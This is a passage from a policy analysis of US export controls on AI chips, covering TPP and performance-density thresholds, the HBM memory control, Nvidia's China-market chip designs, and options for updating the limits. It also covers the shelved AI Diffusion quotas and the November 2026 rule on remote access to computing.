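The B300's speed is one-eighth of Nvidia's figure for the DGX B300. Its area is an upper bound, because the chip consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the 858 square millimeters that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's TPP at 23.6 times the H20's, which implies about 56,000. Published speeds differ slightly between versions of the chip.

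Multiplying by bit length makes the TPP depend less on the choice of number format. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format, 624 trillion in 8-bit and 1,248 trillion in 4-bit, so a government that counted only operations would need a separate limit for each format. The A100's TPP is 4,992 in all three. The TPP also covers chips for scientific work, since 75 trillion 64-bit operations a second give the same TPP as 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

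A chip's speed is only roughly inversely proportional to the length of the numbers it handles. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so designing a chip for very short numbers can more than double its speed with each halving. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers triples the B300's speed and raises its TPP from 36,000 to 54,000. Developers have used 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but its TPP is 3.4 times as high. A fixed TPP limit is therefore somewhat stricter on the B300 than its value for training justifies. The gap between TPP and value for training may close, because Nvidia now lists a 4-bit speed for training on Rubin. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 in either 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

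TPP leaves out sparsity, a feature that Nvidia's data-center chips have had since the A100. The chip can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, and the data sheet lists a higher speed for this case, usually double. BIS did not explain why it counts only the ordinary, or dense, speed, but the choice makes sense because the higher figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip never performs, and developers benefit only if they have first trimmed their model to fit the pattern. Counting sparsity would double the A100's score and raise the B300's by a third, from 54,000 to 72,000, even for customers who never use the feature.

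Excluding sparsity makes data sheets harder to read. An Nvidia reseller's copy of the DGX B300 data sheet gives the 4-bit speed both with and without sparsity but the 8-bit speed only with it. The comparison in Tom's Hardware lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 quadrillion operations a second for the B200 and 10 quadrillion for the B300, but the first figure excludes sparsity and the second includes it. An official who used the B300 figure without correcting for sparsity would calculate an 8-bit TPP of 80,000, twice the correct result.

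### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would have an obvious loophole. A manufacturer could replace the A100 with four chips a quarter of its size, each with a TPP of 1,248, and customers could buy four times as many. In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimeters, of every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in all advanced chips. Each quarter-size A100 would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so dividing TPP by area would still give a performance density of 6.0.

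A designer can lower the density by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon. The H20 has the same die area as the H100 but only 15 percent of its TPP, so its density is 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. This is an expensive way to comply because the manufacturer pays for a large die and sells only a fraction of the performance it could provide. Adding cheap dies with older, planar transistors to the package would not help, because they do not count toward the area.

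Performance density is harder to check than TPP. Data sheets often omit die area, so an official has to rely on the manufacturer or on someone who has opened the package and measured the die. Performance density also rises as factories fit more transistors into each square millimeter. A small gaming chip from a modern factory can therefore score higher than an A100, so BIS needed another criterion to keep such chips out of the entry.

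A computer falls under 4A090 if it contains even one chip that meets the thresholds in 3A090. A commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products with a single such chip. BIS refused because the exemption would let sellers evade the chip control by mounting chips in larger products. 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, and BIS does not count routers, network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers.

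### Links, memory, benchmarks and marketing

TPP and performance density describe only how fast a chip can calculate. A government could also measure how well the chip moves data, how it performs in practice or what its maker sells it for.

| Measure | What it catches | How a designer avoids it | How an official checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Chips suited to large training runs | Slow the links and leave the arithmetic alone | Data sheet, if the rule defines which connections count |
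| Memory bandwidth | Chips suited to inference | Spread the model over more chips with slower memory | Data sheet or a short test |
| Memory capacity | Chips that can hold a large model | Split the model, or store it in shorter numbers | Data sheet, or software that reads the chip's memory size |
| Measured benchmarks | Speed on real work, including the effects of memory and software | Sell the chip with slow software and improve it later | A working chip, agreed software and test conditions |
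| "Designed or marketed" for data centers | Chips sold for large installations | Sell the chip for gaming or workstations | Brochures and sales records, with room for dispute |

BIS has tried the first of these. In 2022, 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 and links that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second in total. A designer could avoid the control by keeping a chip below either threshold, and slower links hurt the customer less than slower arithmetic did. Nvidia used slower links in its A800 and H800. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for their slower links. BIS dropped the link test from 3A090 in 2023 but kept one in 3A991, a less restrictive entry that covers chips that meet either a speed threshold or a link threshold.

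Memory capacity is the easiest of the five to verify but the least informative about a chip. An ordinary server can hold more than a terabyte of memory, several times as much as a B300, and still be far too slow to train a large model. Capacity would be useful only with a measure of speed.

Benchmarks come closest to measuring what a government cares about. Data sheets give theoretical peaks, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's figures assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. But benchmarks are hard to use in a rule, because an exporter needs to classify a chip before selling it, and better software may make the same chip run much faster a year later. Under the 2006 rule, officials compromised by running benchmarks once to choose the weights in a fixed formula, which they then applied to every machine.

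3A090 already includes the marketing criterion. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer chips as they improved. Without the exemption, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4080, a gaming card with a TPP of about 3,100 and a performance density of about 8, would need the same license as an A100.

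Buyers can put gaming cards to other uses, as China's nuclear weapons academy did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could monitor an AI treaty, adopts the American definition of an AI chip but warns that the definition may not last. If developers learned to train large models on pooled consumer cards, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled theirs, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary households, which would raise serious privacy problems. According to the study, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice any large attempt. This is plausible for a warehouse full of gaming cards, but less so for a network of cards in their owners' homes.

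### Why memory has its own control

A chip's arithmetic speed does not always determine how fast it runs a model, as the H20 shows. Its memory holds 96 gigabytes and delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. A model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit format takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, a chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. Reading takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and about 21 on the H100, while the arithmetic takes only half a millisecond on the H20. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster at this task, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

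Serving many users at once reduces this advantage, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. At peak speeds, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and around 295 on the H100. Memory remains important even with many users, because the chip stores a separate record of each user's conversation and must read it for every new token. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic is usually the constraint, and the H100's arithmetic is nearly seven times as fast as the H20's.

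Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. At those rates, the arithmetic available for each byte of memory traffic doubles about every two and a half years, so faster processors help less and less without better memory.

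In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate item, under a new paragraph, 3A090.c, to slow China's production of AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that almost all advanced chips for AI data centers use HBM, for both training and inference, and that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM.

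The new control measures memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a memory stack or package divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7 per square millimeter. BIS used density for much the same reason as with processors. Under a limit on total bandwidth, a chipmaker could use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The control covers any memory above the limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards.

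Until December 2024, BIS's rules on memory factories defined advanced memory by the spacing of its smallest features, which had to be 18 nanometers or less. Manufacturers could avoid this definition by arranging the memory cells more compactly or stacking them in layers, both of which increase density without reducing the spacing. The definition now uses the size of each cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter.

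According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the limit of 2. Yet Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that exports of HBM2, an older generation, generally seem to be allowed. This may be because of a license exception that BIS created along with the control and announced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

The HBM control, 3A090.c, applies only to memory sold separately. If HBM is packaged with a processor and the package's main function is processing, only the processor's TPP and performance density matter. BIS reasoned that the controls on finished chips were sufficient, but they did not cover the H20, whose TPP and performance density were both low enough to keep it out of 3A090. When the memory control took full effect on December 31, 2024, a Chinese chipmaker needed a license to import HBM for its own processors, but 3A090 still allowed a Chinese data center to import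 96 gigabytes of it in every H20.

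## Setting the threshold and keeping it current

After choosing a measure, officials have to set a threshold. If it is too high, foreign buyers can import without a license chips that are good enough to train advanced models, and if it is too low, exporters need licenses for ordinary goods. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, unless it falls in a gap between products.

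In 2022 there was such a gap between two Nvidia data-center chips. The A100, then the standard chip for training large models, had a TPP of 4,992, while the A30, the next most powerful of that generation, had about 2,600. BIS set its limit between them, at 4,800. The government had used the A100 as its yardstick since August, when it sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD notices limiting their exports, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. Nvidia told investors that its notice covered the A100, the newer H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and chip-to-chip links.

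The limit of 4,800 describes a product, whereas the Stanford study of 1995 looked for the performance at which particular weapons uses began. BIS could hardly do the same for AI chips, because training is spread over thousands of them. About 80,000 A100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months. Lowering the limit on single chips makes such a run more expensive but cannot make it impossible.

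A limit set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. BIS can exempt an ordinary product a year later, at the cost of some lost sales, but it cannot recall chips that a Chinese data center has already installed. This favors starting with a low limit, though a few missed chips do little harm. In *Part III*, a proposal for chips that could prove to foreign inspectors how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible. They write that some computing power would escape any system, but probably too little to matter for the most powerful models.

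### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The table gives the limits for processors in entry 3A090. The 2023 rule split the entry into two tiers.

| Rule | Chips covered | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 or more, and links of 600 GB/s or more | License |
| October 2023, upper tier (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more | License |
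| October 2023, lower tier (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can require a license |

Besides dropping the link test, the 2023 rule covered weaker chips if they had high performance for their area. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that some chips below the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models. It did not explain how it chose 1,600, 2,400 or the density figures, though one of those, 5.92, is just below the A100's density of 6.0.

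The density limits are easier to understand as minimum chip sizes. A data-center chip with a TPP just below 2,400 falls outside both tiers only if its density is under 3.2, so it needs at least 750 square millimeters of silicon. A chip just above 2,400 needs a density under 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimeters, or nearly two dies of the largest size a factory can print. The best chip a company could sensibly design for unrestricted sale to China was therefore one very large die with a TPP just under 2,400, which is almost exactly what Nvidia built.

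### How Nvidia designed to the limits

| Chip | What Nvidia changed | When sales began | When the government closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Cut the A100's links from 600 to 400 GB/s | November 2022 | October 2023 |
| H800 | Cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s, and most of its 64-bit arithmetic | March 2023 | October 2023 |
| H20 | Cut the H100's arithmetic by 85 percent and gave it more and faster memory | Early 2024 | April 2025 |

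The A800 and H800 kept all the arithmetic performance that AI training uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe their silicon as basically identical to that of the unrestricted chips. The H800's TPP was 15,832, more than three times the limit, but its links were too slow for the rule to apply. BIS closed this gap by removing the link-speed test, according to the National Law Review. The new rule was to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia to comply immediately for its most powerful data-center chips. Chinese companies had been able to buy nearly full-strength training chips for about a year after the first rule.

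Nvidia then designed chips to fit under the new limits. The H20's TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit, and its density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. Two smaller chips for the Chinese market also came close to the thresholds. By Nvidia's published speeds, the L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 at which the density tests begin.

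The H20 was a much weaker training chip than the H800, so the second rule restricted training more than the first. But the H20 ran finished models well, and this work, called inference, became a larger part of AI computing as developers built models that reason at length before answering. On April 9, 2025, about 17 months after the 2023 limits took effect, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that such chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

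The government had brought back the link criterion that BIS dropped in 2023 and added memory, which 3A090 had never counted in a finished chip. It did this by letter, without changing the limits in 3A090. A letter is quick to issue and can name a product, but other companies cannot look up the limit in the regulations. In 2022, BIS published a rule within six weeks of the August notices.

Each rule left chipmakers free to improve whatever it did not measure, and the government took a year or more to respond. Faster responses would have helped. So would a rule that set separate limits on arithmetic, memory and links and required a license for any chip that exceeded one of them, though such a rule would also restrict a larger number of ordinary products.

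### Gaming chips and chips just below the limit

The 2022 rule hardly affected gaming cards, because they lack fast links. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4090 five days after BIS announced that rule. The card's TPP is about 5,300, above the limit, but it connects to other cards only through the computer's ordinary expansion slot. When BIS removed the link test, it needed another way to avoid restricting such products.

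The exemption for chips not meant for data centers served this purpose, but it has its own fixed ceiling, a TPP of 4,800, which the RTX 4090 already exceeded. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It did the same with the next generation in January 2025. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750.

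BIS created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for chips that fell between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous. It was open to lower-tier data-center chips and to gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Before the first shipment to China, the exporter had to notify BIS, which had 25 calendar days to consult other agencies and decide whether to require a license. If nobody objected, the exporter received a confirmation number to enter in the customs filing. Sales to military users did not qualify.

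In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) corrected the details of the notice requirement. The notice had to state the chip's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or other document showing what the chip was designed for and how its maker marketed it. One notice could cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same user, up to a stated quantity and value. Sales to countries of lesser concern moved to a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which required no notice. The 25-day period paused if the government ran out of appropriated funds, a disaster struck or the computer system failed for several days.

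Unlike a single limit, a notification tier lets officials see what companies are selling and to whom before the chips leave, and stop one sale without rewriting the rule. But chip designers treated the tier's lower edge as the new limit. Nvidia did not need to notify anyone about the H20 because its TPP was 32 points below that edge.

### What a fixed limit catches as chips improve

The figure of 4,800 has not changed since 2022. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, published in 2023 by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that BIS would update its rules at least annually. BIS has changed many other parts of the rules, but Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes includes no new performance limit for chips.

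The best chips now far exceed the limit. The B300's TPP of 54,000 is nearly 11 times the A100's. The limit was 96 percent of the A100's TPP and 30 percent of the H100's, but it is 9 percent of the B300's and about 3 percent of Rubin's.

Forecasts depend on which chips the forecaster counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-center chips and found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62 percent a year. The research group Epoch AI studied 170 devices from several makers, treated tensor cores separately, and found growth of 36 percent a year. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies 138 percent, but it compares 16-bit speeds in 2016 with 4-bit speeds in 2024. TPP removes most of the gain from shorter numbers, so the 16-bit rates are the better guide.

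| Annual growth | Increase over five years | TPP of the best chip, starting from the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 percent (Epoch AI) | 4.7 times | about 250,000 |
| 62 percent (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 11 times | about 610,000 |

At the higher rate, a limit of 4,800 would be less than 1 percent of the best chip's TPP after five years. Growth over the roughly five years from the A100 to the B300 closely matches that rate, and Rubin is well ahead of it.

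The effect on ordinary goods is harder to predict. The AI circuits in many recent laptop processors perform 40 to 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of 320 to 400. If these processors also improved elevenfold in five years, their TPP would reach about 3,500 to 4,400, and nearly every new laptop would be near the limit of 4,800. But consumer chips have to be cheap and run on little power, and they have improved much more slowly. From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose only 27 percent in 27 months, or about 11 percent a year. At that pace, the TPP of Nvidia's second-best 2025 gaming card, the RTX 5080, would go from about 3,600 to 6,100 in five years. A fixed limit would then catch expensive gaming computers but few laptops.

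The limits already cover almost all new data-center chips. At the H100's performance density of 19.4, a chip needs only 82 square millimeters of silicon, a tenth of the H100's area, to reach a TPP of 1,600. Keeping the data-center limits fixed would bring in few additional types of AI chip and would mostly widen the gap between what American and Chinese buyers can obtain. BIS could therefore raise the ceiling for consumer chips as gaming cards improve and leave the data-center limits alone, although gaming cards would then become more attractive substitutes for buyers in China.

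### What companies asked for and how BIS replied

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule from companies and others, and answered them in the 2023 rule. A member of Congress forwarded a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad and would let foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, replace basic American products. Another commenter warned that smaller firms would "over-comply" and turn down lawful sales because they could not tell where the limits were. BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible. It denied that only a handful of experts could understand them, but it simplified the calculation. The 2023 rule still caused some confusion, because BIS said in one reply that it was keeping the link-speed test in 3A090, even though the same rule removed that test.

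The other main complaint was unpredictability. Commenters wanted BIS to consult industry before publishing a rule and to allow more time before it took effect. BIS answered that six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. It published the rules as "interim final" rules, which take effect first and are open to comment afterwards. The risk of stockpiling is a convincing reason not to announce a particular change in advance, since buyers did rush to order chips whenever they expected new limits. It is a weaker reason for not saying how BIS will choose future limits. A chip takes years to design, and a maker that meets every published limit can still suddenly lose its market. After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and commitments.

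Commenters also pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership. BIS promised regular reviews, including of numerical limits that "over time may need to be reevaluated", but gave no timetable or formula. One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy reasons behind its existing limits for electronics and computers. BIS said it tries to share such background with its industry advisers, particularly in closed meetings.

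### Three ways to update a limit

A fixed limit suits a government that wants its lead to grow. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited this policy when it answered commenters. A fixed limit carries out the policy without further decisions, because the lead grows whenever American chips improve. It is also the simplest option for exporters, if BIS leaves it unchanged. Its drawback is that it slowly spreads to consumer goods.

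A limit that rises with the market would preserve the lead without increasing it. In 2022 the limit was 30 percent of the H100's TPP. If BIS had kept it at 30 percent of the best chip, it would have risen to about 16,400 with the B300, and the H100 would have become freely exportable. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a 30 percent limit would delay exports of a chip by about two and a half years, roughly the lead of a couple of generations that Sullivan considered too small. The 1990s thresholds also rose with the market, but because officials raised them to match ordinary computers, they ended up covering almost nothing of military value. A limit set at a fixed percentage of the best AI chip would avoid this problem, but it would eventually let Chinese companies buy every chip.

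The Bureau of Industry and Security has used a fixed timetable once, in a related rule from January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule makes factories and packaging companies presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for example by attesting that the chip has few enough transistors. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the limits as 30 billion transistors at first, 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Everyone can plan around such a schedule, and the limit rises slowly compared with the transistor counts of leading chips. Nvidia's best chip went from 54 billion transistors in 2020 to 208 billion in 2025. A similar schedule for the consumer exemption would answer much of the complaint about overreach while loosening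 the controls only slightly.

The third choice is to tie the limit to the best chip available in China. Supporters argue that denying buyers something they can get at home loses sales and achieves nothing. BIS partly accepted this argument in 2023, when it described its controls as aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make, and asked the public for information on Chinese capabilities. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider Huawei's Ascend 910C the best Chinese-made AI chip. It performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, more than two and a half times the American limit. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review, so Chinese buyers could in principle get chips somewhat better than the 910C (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

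This approach ignores quantity. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would probably fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. If Huawei can make one good chip for every twenty of Nvidia's, a limit set at Huawei's best chip would allow China to import far more computing power than it can produce. Commerce and GAO had a similar dispute in the 1990s over what made a computer "available" abroad. A sound version of the rule would set the limit at the performance of the best chip that Chinese factories make in large numbers at a competitive price. That figure is much harder to establish than a chip's TPP, because it depends on factory yields that Chinese companies keep secret, and both Nvidia and Huawei would gain if Washington overestimated it.

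BIS also asked in 2023 for a way to avoid the choice. It suggested exempting chips sold in closed sets (of up to 256, for example) that could exchange data quickly among themselves but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second outside the set. Cryptographic keys in tamperproof circuits would let each chip recognize the others. A customer could train small and medium-sized models on such a set, however fast its chips were, but could not link many sets together to train a very large model. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, how soon they could reach the market and how many customers would want them.

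## Counting chips together: clusters, data centers and rented computing

Entry 3A090 applies to each chip separately, so under that entry a buyer who needs no license for one chip needs none for 50,000. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Since 2022, BIS has tried several ways to control the total computing power located in one building or country, or available to one company or group of customers.

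### The supercomputer definition of 2022

The October 2022 rule that created 3A090 also restricted what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls supercomputer end use. Exporters needed a license for many kinds of chips and computers, including some far below the 3A090 limits, if they knew the items would go into a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ floating-point operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is the volume of 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high.

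This definition dealt with the clustering problem that GAO had described in 2000, because it adds up the performance of every machine in the system. About 1,500 H100s meet its 64-bit threshold for a supercomputer. It could also cover chips that individually needed no license under 3A090, such as the H20, which performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second. About 4,500 H20s in one hall would qualify.

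But the definition measures the arithmetic that scientists use, and it did not cover the best-known Chinese training cluster. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had removed most of the H800's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, and at 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second per chip, the cluster totaled 137 petaflops, below the 200-petaflop threshold. An official could instead count operations in TF32, an Nvidia format that accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. The same cluster would then score about 1,000 petaflops, above the threshold.

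An operator could also avoid the volume limit by spacing out its servers. Fifteen hundred H100s in 400 rack spaces works out at one eight-chip server for every 34 square feet of floor. If the servers were spaced more widely than that, no part of the hall of the stated size would reach 100 petaflops, however many chips the building held. The extra floor and cable would cost little compared with the servers, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. The control also didn't apply outside China, so it didn't cover a supercomputer in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant.

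### Quotas for countries and companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited chip totals in most of the world. It was published on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Close partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan would have been exempt from licensing. License applications for most other countries would have had a presumption of approval, while those for China and the other arms-embargoed countries would have had a presumption of denial.

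The presumption of approval for the middle tier lasted only until a country used up its quota, which BIS set in total TPP. The table converts the main figures into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Allowance or trigger | Total TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Shipment to a close partner that required a certification to BIS in advance | 253 million | 16,000 |
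| Middle-tier country, 2025 through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved company in one middle-tier country, over two years | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes the small-purchase allowance, which a buyer could divide among any number of shipments. According to JD Supra, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the group of close partners, including by selling access to them as a cloud service.

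Large companies could escape the country quotas by becoming validated end users, customers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes two kinds. A "universal" validated end user, which had to come from the United States or a close partner, could build data centers around the world under a single authorization. It could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing outside the close partners and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A "national" validated end user received its own quota in each country. BIS explained in its answers to exporters' questions that a company's licensed purchases would count against the host country's quota until it gained this status, and later purchases only against its own.

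With quotas, officials would not have had to guess what each data center was for, but they would have had to keep a running total of chip imports for well over a hundred countries. The quotas also restricted a Polish university in the same way as a Polish company renting computing to a Chinese one. Industry and American allies protested. In May 2025, the month companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, so nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked.

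The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the idea in early 2026 with a draft rule whose requirements depended on the number of chips, but withdrew it in March. A quota did take effect in January 2026, when BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. BIS capped total shipments of each product to China at half the amount American customers had bought, and required sellers to show that the Chinese buyer would screen remote users. The cap protects American supply but does little to limit China's computing power. If American customers bought a million H200s, half a million could in principle go to China, with a total TPP of about 7.9 billion.

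### Why renting was legal

Renting computing power was a simpler way for a Chinese company to get around the limits than importing chips. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that, before November 2026, data centers could offer remote access to customers in countries that could not import the chips. Customers sent in data and received results without any controlled item being moved.

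From 2023, exporters needed a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship AI chips almost anywhere for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. One version of the BIS regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad. Alibaba therefore could not equip its own data center in Malaysia with H100s without a license, but it could become the main customer of a data center owned by another company.

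Companies built businesses on this difference. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in that region. It added that BIS could already have restricted such rentals by attaching conditions to export licenses but had not, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

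### The remote-access control of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the EAR is the end-use control on remote access. It restricts the hardware rather than treating computer rental as an export. A sender needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant" volume of computing (more than 12,000,000 TPP in total) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The control applies worldwide, and BIS reviews license applications case by case.

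Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and tells the seller that it will rent 500 of them to a Chinese game studio. Those 500 have a total TPP of 7.9 million, so section 744.24 does not require a license. Six months later the studio wants 500 more, which would raise the total to 15.8 million. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though no chip moves, so the company must get a license before it agrees. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export.

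The seller's duty depends on what it knows. Under the EAR, a company knows something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. If the Japanese cloud company lied about its tenant and the seller had checked properly, the cloud company, not the seller, would be in violation.

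Three provisions close obvious loopholes. Computing that reaches a Chinese company indirectly, for example through a reseller, counts toward the total. So does computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The usual *de minimis* exemption, for foreign products with a small share of American content by value, does not apply, so a cloud company cannot avoid the control by having the chips built into a foreign-made machine.

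One large exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers them less dangerous. But they run on the same chips as other AI models, and a data center's owner may find it hard to tell what a tenant is computing. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also has an ambitious program to train AI models.

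It is also unclear which customers' computing counts together. Morrison Foerster describes a total for companies headquartered in China, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves those companies from the rest. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing for "an entity". If the limit applies to all Chinese customers together, two of them with 400 H100s each would put a data center over it, but if it applies to each customer separately, even ten with 700 each would not. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how computing is added up to be central issues in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS took no comments beforehand. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the agency cited its authority under the 2018 act to skip that step.

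### Existing services and past deployments

Data centers that already supplied more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily repossess chips in Johor or Jakarta, so it is threatening to restrict the operator's future purchases instead. That threat should matter more to a cloud company that plans to keep growing than to one that has all the hardware it needs.

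Lawyers dispute what the rule implies about past exports. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since exporters already needed a license to ship AI chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. Morrison Foerster objects that BIS makes significant but contestable assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers with such customers. The disagreement probably depends on how one reads the word "for". If a Malaysian company bought chips before the rule to fill a contract with Alibaba, one could argue that the exporter shipped them "for" Alibaba and so needed a license. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the data centers' position, as does BIS's own example, which concerned a Chinese company that owned the equipment rather than one that rented it.

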